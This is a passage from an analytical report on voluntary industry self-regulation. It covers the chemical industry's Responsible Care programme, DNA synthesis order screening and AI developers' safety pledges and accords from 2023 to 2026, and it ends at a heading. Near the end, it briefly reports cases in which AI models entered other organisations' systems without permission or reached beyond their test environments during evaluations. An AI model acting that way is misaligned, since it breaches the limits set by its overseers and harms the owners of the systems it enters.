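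Distrust seems to be a common cause of such codes. Jennifer Nash compared codes across American trade associations and found that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

Canada's chemical association began the programme in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified its own version in October 1989. The British association adopted the guidelines the same year and later made them compulsory for members, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). In many other countries, a company can belong to the national association without taking part, according to *Voluntary Codes*.

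### A code without an inspector

The American association had about 180 members, which together produced most of the industry's output. Each member had to accept ten general principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and the safety of products after sale.

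The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply either by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association let members move at their own pace as long as they reported some progress. Officially, it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings where leading companies could advise or embarrass those making less progress.

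The association was lenient for several reasons. Antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association's board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. The association also wanted to keep as many members as possible, and its original purpose was to protect them from harmful regulation. Expelling a large company would probably have weakened the association's lobbying.

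### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of these companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

The emissions figures came from the government's Toxic Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Some chemicals are much more harmful per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the smallest spill a company must report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

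They also adjusted for plant size and product type, because large plants, and plants making certain products, emit more however well they are run. For each type of product and each year, they estimated the normal emissions of a plant of a given size, then scored each plant by how far above or below this it was. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

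Members improved more slowly than non-members. After King and Lenox allowed for differences such as size and past emissions, the gap was 0.045 a year, which is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of 0.8 between scores.

A second method compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This estimate depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. There is therefore fairly good evidence that members improved no faster than non-members, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

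The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1989, the annual rate at which emissions fell increased by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

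The data had some weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a figure for the change in output, which companies filled in inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft.

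A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. The programme would look more effective than it was if careful companies were the most likely to join, and less effective if companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining, the study used influences that made the company more likely to join but had no other effect on the plant being studied. Some of these influences came from the company's other plants. For example, if local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow already has to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires, so joining costs it less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana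 also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana.

This method doesn't work for companies with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other influences: whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. All the plants in the sample were reducing their pollution by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out nearly four years of progress. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, rose by 15.1%.

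The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution intensity in most of its analyses and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The method would also fail if Dow's engineers applied what they had learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. But that would make members look cleaner, so it can't explain why they looked dirtier. Neither version of the paper provides evidence that the programme reduced pollution on average.

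One possible explanation for an increase in pollution is that members had less to fear from critics. After a spill, a member could point to the code as proof that it had followed accepted practice, so it might have put less effort into preventing pollution.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion, that membership reduced accidents. They assumed that regulatory pressure over pollution affected a company's decision to join but did not directly affect its accidents. This is debatable, because a plant that replaces a toxic solvent to satisfy pollution inspectors may also become less likely to catch fire. But the difference from the pollution results is plausible, because companies had more reason to follow the safety codes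 than the pollution code. An explosion damages a company's own equipment and attracts press coverage, while routine emissions usually do neither.

### Why poor performers belonged

King and Lenox found that companies with unusually high emissions for their size and products were more likely to be members. A voluntary programme suffers from adverse selection when it attracts the worst performers. Lenox (2004) treats this as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, which draws on his 2003 research with Nash. He also includes free riding and moral hazard, where companies make less effort once they have joined.

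Both problems would arise in the earlier club example if nobody checked whether members met the standard. The careless company, which had stayed out because the standard cost too much, could pay a fee of 1 for a certificate worth 12, ignore the standard and gain 11. The average company, for which meeting the standard cost 10, would gain 1 by complying and 11 by pretending to. Once customers found out, the certificate would lose its value, and even the careful company would have no reason to pay for it.

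Responsible Care did not break down in this way during the 1990s. Companies that joined after 1990 tended to be somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out, but so did companies that left. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

The 1990 figures are also weaker evidence of adverse selection than they appear. The association made the code compulsory for existing members, so many of the heavily polluting members had probably joined for the lobbying, before the code existed. Poor performers may also have had honest reasons to join, since they had the most to learn from other members.

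### How the programme helped its members

If Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, companies' reasons for keeping it going are less obvious. Barnett and King looked for an answer in share prices. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with what they would have expected from the overall market. The sample contained 735 companies.

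| Period | Average fall in the share price of other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

For a company worth $10 billion, a 1.1% fall after an accident at someone else's plant is a loss of $110 million. Barnett and King think companies were more afraid of another large disaster than of losses of this size, and they do not claim that such losses led companies to create the programme.

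Many things changed after 1989, so the table can't show that Responsible Care reduced the losses. Fading memory of Bhopal does not seem to explain the change, since measures of the time since the disaster did not account for it. Better evidence comes from comparing accidents at members of the trade association with accidents at non-members. Before the programme, an accident at a member cut other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it cut them by about 0.3 points less. These figures allow for the number of injuries and whether anyone died.

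Barnett and King suggest that the programme calmed investors and the public through better communication. Its first code dealt with neighbours and emergencies. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice service. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, although he still expected accidents. This explanation is plausible, but Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated.

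Members' share prices were no better protected from other companies' accidents than those of non-members. The programme therefore provided a public good for the industry, but companies still had some private reasons to take part. An average accident reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and a death reduced it by a further 2.6%, so each company had a financial reason to reassure its neighbours. Big chemical companies also buy from and sell to smaller ones, and anecdotal evidence suggests that they have pressed suppliers to comply.

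Responsible Care could be useful to its members even if their pollution didn't fall. King and Lenox compare the industry with fishermen who share a fishery. Overfishing leaves the fishermen with fewer fish, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly if it damages the industry's reputation, and a trade association can protect that reputation by changing what people think. AI developers are in a similar position if their main fear is how the public will react to a rival's accident. A joint programme of briefings and published safety policies might reduce that fear without making any model safer.

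### Outside audits

In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews in which companies examined one another's management systems but did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, which covered their headquarters and a sample of plants. Members must renew their certificates every three years.

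Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that in 1988 government rules covered only 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required, but by 2002 they covered 75%. By then, companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme, which no longer set them apart.

Criticism from researchers also seems to have mattered. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Barnett and King add that new leaders, appointed partly because of such studies, reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

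The auditors still check management systems, not results. To be certified, a company must show that it sets environmental goals and monitors its progress, but it doesn't have to meet a particular emissions limit.

In a preliminary analysis of plants between 1995 and 2010, Vidovic and colleagues found that certification lowered members' emissions relative to other chemical plants. But members' plants still polluted more than the others, and their emissions did not begin to fall faster after 2005. This looks more like a single modest improvement than a lasting change in how companies behaved. After 2005, the study counted only certified companies as members, which could make certification look more effective than it was if the worst performers failed certification or dropped out.

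### Which conditions held

Shared loss helps explain why the companies reached an agreement. Bhopal made them more vulnerable to one another's accidents, and within five years they had adopted a code. The companies with the most to lose were the most likely to belong, since King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. But shared loss did not make the agreement effective against pollution. It gave companies a reason to improve their reputations, which they could do without making their plants cleaner.

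Companies could afford to comply, largely because each set its own targets. They also faced a real threat of legislation, and their code was weak, as Maxwell and his co-authors would expect of rules meant to prevent a stricter law. By 2002 the government had made much of the code compulsory, which suggests that the code did not prevent a stricter law for long.

The programme only partly met the condition that there be few parties. The members were about a tenth of the companies in the industry, but they included most of the largest ones, and Olson thought that dominant members like these could sustain a group's collective effort.

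Responsible Care offered members hardly any exclusive benefits, because non-members also gained from the calmer response to accidents. It imposed hardly any penalties either, because members had little reason to fear expulsion. Conduct was easier to check than in most industries because anyone could look up how much a plant had emitted, but the code set no limit to compare it with.

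## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

The companies that make DNA to order agreed on common safeguards in 2009 without first having a disaster. The chemical industry had written its code after Bhopal, and the nuclear utilities had founded INPO after Three Mile Island. The DNA companies' agreement covered most of the market, but it was still voluntary 17 years later, and by then some of the companies were asking for a law.

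### What careful suppliers pay for

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website, pay by credit card and receive the DNA by express mail. Vaccine developers, drug companies and university laboratories use the service. Around 2010, some 50 companies, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, made gene-length DNA, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

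A few of the sequences customers could order might help someone build a pathogen, so suppliers use software to compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens. If the software finds a close match, an employee works out what the sequence does, who the customer is and why they want it.

Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American supplier founded in 2001, at first checked only its customers, but it began screening their orders too after the anthrax letters of that year. The software flagged many sequences, which staff investigated at the company's expense, but they had not found any customer with bad intentions by the time *Double-Edged DNA* appeared. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered part of the genome of a newly discovered virus, presumably for a vaccine. Blue Heron investigated, decided the order was legitimate and filled it.

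Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that doesn't screen may get the sale. Gammack has an interest in saying this because his own company sells synthetic DNA, but it is what we would expect from the two-firm example.

Falling prices make the problem worse. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, told KPBS (2019) that genes were getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a possible match still takes up a highly paid employee's time. If screening costs an average of $5 an order, that is 1% of a $500 order but 10% of a $50 one, so as prices fall, a company that skips screening can undercut its rivals by a larger percentage.

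### The 2009 standards dispute

By the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers were screening orders, but their methods varied and a few companies refused to screen. In 2006 Blue Heron and six others formed a group to make their methods more consistent. Working with the FBI, they had a way to report suspicious orders ready in October 2007. But the group depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive, which fits Keohane's warning that a useful institution still needs someone willing to pay for organising it.

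Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed in 2008 that security should not be an area of competition, and drafted a code of conduct that required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every match the screening software found.

In 2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and no expert would review the results. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped write the IASB code, called this "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. He feared that one company with a lower standard could push the others to lower theirs.

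Other companies objected that the automated system was less capable than the screening they already did, and by September DNA2.0 and GENEART had backed down. The two companies began meeting other large suppliers in secret instead of joining the IASB.

The IASB finished its code that November at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The group's five members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai did so soon afterwards. According to Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, GENEART and Blue Heron had both said their screening was already close to what the code required. But they declined to sign because the code left important technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. "It is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything," Blue Heron's chief scientist said at the time.

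Two weeks after the workshop, five large suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). They were Blue Heron, DNA2.0 (now ATUM), GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, and they claimed to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Their protocol required an expert to examine flagged orders, so the two companies that had wanted to do without experts had accepted them. Members also had to check their customers, report suspicious orders to the police or the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years.

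The two standards were almost the same in substance and differed mainly in who controlled them. Any interested company could help write the IASB code, while the five IGSC members wrote their protocol in private and kept the right to change it. Smaller companies worried that nobody would listen to them.

The dispute had therefore shifted from how carefully to screen to who would be in charge, which is a bargaining problem in Fearon's sense. It ended within months, perhaps because losing it did little harm. A company prepared for one standard could meet the other with hardly any extra work.

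### Why the consortium's protocol prevailed

The five companies' protocol most likely won because of their combined size. Maurer had predicted that the standards war would end once enough companies joined one side, and these five had 80% of the capacity, which was enough from the day they announced their protocol.

Pressure from customers seems to have mattered less. The IASB planned to give companies that followed its code a seal for their websites, and it was possible that big buyers would refuse to deal with suppliers that didn't screen. But drug companies were unlikely to trust the seal without further checks. In an editorial, *Nature* also hoped that customers would put pressure on the holdouts, but conceded this was "just a hope".

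The US government had more influence, although it issued no binding rules. A federal advisory board had recommended in December 2006 that the government require screening. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, partly because they feared a law would put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad. At the Cambridge workshop, they said a single industry code would help persuade other countries and that their own draft guidelines would appear by the end of the year. The IGSC announced its protocol only days before the draft came out on 27 November. The five companies may have wanted a standard in place first, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

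The draft could have made screening worse, because companies may do no more than an official minimum requires. It recommended a simpler method than either industry standard, aimed mainly at pathogens that the government already controlled. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies that favoured cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that others would follow to stay competitive.

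The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance was still voluntary. SynBioBeta (2018) reports that the consortium later updated its protocol, partly to stay in line with it.

### Members, non-members and new machines

The IGSC still represented most of the world's capacity in early 2026, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But it does little to check its members, an arrangement Gammack calls "largely an honor system". EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains that a company must show that it can screen before it joins, but the consortium does not require another test after that.

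The IASB planned to certify companies every year and considered sending them fake orders to see whether they noticed. The large companies' protocol included the expert review that the IASB wanted, but no comparable inspections.

Inspection would be difficult in any case, because specialists don't fully agree on which sequences a supplier should flag. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes an IGSC working group's attempt to build a common test. Four developers ran the same sequences through their screening tools so the group could set a baseline for accuracy. A test like this can compare tools, but it can't show whether a supplier's employees follow up on flagged orders.

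The goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation, are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The organisation presumably believes that suppliers fall short of both goals now.

The consortium has no authority over companies that never joined. Its five founders had four-fifths of the industry's capacity in 2009, but about 45 other companies shared the rest. A customer turned away by one company can try another, so a single supplier that doesn't screen weakens the protection the others provide. Screening by most suppliers is still useful, because a refused order can give the police a name to investigate.

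Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so their manufacturers also have to take part by building in screening. Monrad and his colleagues at Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines. They also warn that advances in AI may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers update them.

### The government as a customer

In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring all federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the screening guidelines. Screening would then bring these companies business instead of only costing them money.

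Suppose a DNA supplier makes a profit of 100 a year, and by not screening orders it could save 5 and win another 3 from slower competitors. If a rule barred federally funded laboratories from buying from suppliers that don't screen, the supplier would lose money by not screening once those laboratories provided more than 8 of its profit. But if the government had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting the violation, the laboratories would have to provide more than 80. Such a rule therefore works best on companies that sell a lot to public researchers, and only if somebody checks whether those companies screen.

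HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended the Biden administration's voluntary advice to users of synthetic DNA. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House science office (OSTP) announced in April 2024, anyone with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders.

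Suppliers responded to the American requirements. In its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, the European company Eurofins Genomics publicly stated that it met them, and Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* explicitly mentions the rule on federally funded buyers. The purchasing rule thus affected suppliers that might have ignored a request from the IGSC. But both companies were vouching for themselves, which takes very little effort.

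The suppliers' duties under the framework were due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The advocacy group ARI warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that swings in policy between administrations could weaken the incentive to invest in screening. Confusion remained in October 2026, when suppliers faced a stricter technical standard without the guidance officials had promised, according to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026).

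The White House finally published a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several improvements:

- Suppliers need certification, and must use screening systems that the standards agency NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, so the government no longer has to take their word.
- Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
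- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them still has little financial reason to screen. A future president could also revise it, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

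Only Congress can close these gaps for the whole country. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders, and a similar bill was before the House in November 2026. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives had little to lose by signing, since the law would regulate a different industry.

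Established suppliers might want a screening law partly because it would be harder on small competitors, which would have to spread the cost of software and staff over fewer orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. Free screening software would reduce the established suppliers' advantage, and at least one open-source tool already exists.

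Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins argues that rules on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Eurofins' statement is a small piece of evidence for this.

### Agreement without an accident

The DNA companies show that rivals can agree on safety rules without a disaster first. They did have some warnings, such as when scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening as the product of a series of reactive steps. But none of these warnings was an accident at a DNA supplier.

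The companies that founded the 2009 protocol for screening synthetic DNA orders mostly wrote down what they already did, whereas members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) let inspectors into their plants and paid for a permanent staff. The DNA companies' agreement is therefore not a counterexample to the idea that rivals need a disaster before they will accept expensive rules and inspections.

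The free-rider account explains fairly well why some companies stayed out. They benefit from the public's confidence in the industry without paying for screening, and they can sell to customers who don't want to wait. This sales advantage may grow as more companies join, because fewer non-screening companies compete for those customers, and the last companies would then be the hardest to recruit.

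Club theory, in which a certificate gains value by excluding careless companies, is less helpful here. Even if a DNA screening club had a respected certificate and loyal members, a buyer could place a dangerous order with a company outside it. A public list of certified suppliers would also help that buyer by showing which companies are not on it. Monrad and colleagues want malicious buyers to be unsure which suppliers screen properly, but honest buyers need to know.

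Of the six conditions, bearable cost held most clearly in 2009, though falling DNA prices have since made screening a heavier burden. There were few large suppliers, but dozens of companies could fill a dangerous order. The companies feared a shared loss that none of them had yet suffered, and most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. Their conduct was hard to check, and the consortium hardly tried. Exclusive benefits were weak until the government began to use its purchasing power. The threat of law was also weak. Officials had already chosen voluntary guidelines when the consortium formed, though they planned to decide after a few years whether these were enough.

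## AI developers' pledges to governments, 2023–2026

AI developers have made most of their joint promises because a government called them together and asked, whereas the DNA companies wrote their own screening protocol. The developers made four prominent sets of promises this way between July 2023 and November 2026, none of which set a penalty for breaking them.

| Pledge | Who signed | Who did not | Testing | Enforcement |
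|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then nine more | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Staff and outsiders test models before release | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | The original seven, xAI, Mistral, China's Zhipu and six others, then four more | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu | Each company tests against limits it has set itself | None, but the limits must be public |
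| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers | An outside auditor assesses each company's controls | None stated |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six others | Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Chinese developers | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None stated |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all four.

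### From the White House to Seoul

The Biden administration wanted the 2023 commitments to make AI products safe before release, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). The companies promised to test new models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease. The promises applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and would lapse once regulations covered the same issues.

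The Seoul commitments went further by having each company promise to decide in advance which risks from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. Each company sets its own limit, in effect licensing itself, so one company could release a model that another would have to withhold. For example, one company might refuse to release a model that gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, while another might set its limit at help for trained scientists.

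The companies also promised to publish these limits by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted published safety frameworks from twelve of the 20 companies that had signed by then. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticises the summit's programme for leaving out any follow-up, so the companies that missed the deadline had little reason to fear embarrassment in Paris. The columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the summit should have turned the voluntary promises into requirements to test models before release and share the results. The United States refused to sign even the summit's vague final statement.

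Companies that published their frameworks could still disagree with critics about what they had promised. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests. Google had labelled the release experimental and said it was keeping its promises.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although two others joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the Chinese technology ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about how their systems work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted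 that these commitments closely resembled those of Western companies, though the Chinese text was less specific about what would stop a release. Chinese and Western developers were apparently willing to promise safety testing, but they had no arrangement for checking on one another.

### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance by scoring all 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 53%. The seven original signatories averaged about 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

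Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that nobody outside the company could tell whether it was keeping its promise. The company may still have protected its models, since a careful company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

The gap between the two groups fits the idea that well-known firms do the most to protect a shared reputation because they have the most to lose. It may also exist because the later group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which are not frontier developers, so some of the promises had little to do with their business. Since the study scored only signatories, it can't show whether the promises changed what any firm did.

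These scores describe companies' conduct before the current generation of models. In two later ratings, both in 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave no developer better than a C+ for its safety practices. These grades provide little evidence of broken promises, because a company can keep a weak promise and still deserve a low grade.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

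OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the most pledges, but both have made parts of their own safety rules depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

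Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, although an earlier version already let it relax some safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Anthropic dropped the promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

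Critics can call both changes free-riding, while the companies can call them a reasonable refusal to be the only careful one. It is hard to tell which description fits because, as in the two-firm example, a free rider and an honest cooperator would both skip testing once a rival had skipped it. They behave differently only while the rival is still testing, when the free rider skips anyway and the honest cooperator keeps testing, giving up the extra profit to keep the arrangement going.

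OpenAI's clause looks more like honest cooperation by this test, because OpenAI can use it only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Announcing the response in advance might even deter a competitor. Anthropic's revised policy depends on who is ahead rather than who is being careful. If every developer would pause only when it had a significant lead, nobody would pause in a close race, even if they were all careful and would have preferred to stop together. Anthropic can reasonably reply that if one company paused in a close race, it would mostly give the lead to someone else.

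Public statements don't show whether the companies intend to cooperate. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. A company that sincerely wanted to cooperate would support a slowdown. But a free rider that expected the proposal to fail could also support it without expecting to give anything up, and President Trump's opposition made failure likely. A company would be more convincing if it let an independent body decide whether its competitors had been careless, instead of judging this for itself.

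An independent judge would also reduce mistakes. Suppose two careful companies each have a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has stopped testing, and that either would then stop testing for good. The chance that both are still testing after ten rounds is about 36%. If the error rate is only 1% per round, that chance rises to about 82%.

Conditional rules work less well as the number of companies grows. When one of two companies commits a breach, the other can punish it by relaxing its own safeguards. With twelve companies, the same response also takes business from ten that did nothing wrong. Some of those may then relax their own safeguards, so a single careless newcomer could start a chain of such responses.

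The clauses are also in tension with the commitments both companies signed in Seoul. The promise not to release a model above an intolerable level of risk made no exception for competitors' actions. But each company sets its own limit, so it can avoid openly breaking the promise by raising the limit.

### The White House accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. By the end of September he was endorsing what he called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the other direction.

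The accord of 29 September followed embarrassing incidents at three AI developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

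Each signatory accepted four duties, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
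- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies accepted these duties whether or not any law required them, and regardless of what competitors did. They could do this because the duties concern procedures. No company promised to hold back a model, so none risked losing much to a competitor that broke its word.

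The accord provides no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company's auditor might spend weeks trying to get a model to break out of its test environment, while another's might only confirm that the company keeps records of such attempts. Both audits would be external, but customers could not usefully compare the results. This may change, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

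On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set some dates. CNA and Sputnik quote the White House statement, which contains the following milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
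| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but will only "aim" to hold the board meetings. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they might be expected to apply. That might be useful if the auditors helped write the standards, but it could also leave each company to tell its auditor what counts as good enough. The roadmap is only a plan with a timetable, so the controls themselves may come much later.

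Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor and agree on what the auditor may see. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that nobody could yet carry out their two most demanding kinds of audit, so the first audits will probably be limited.

### The Paris call

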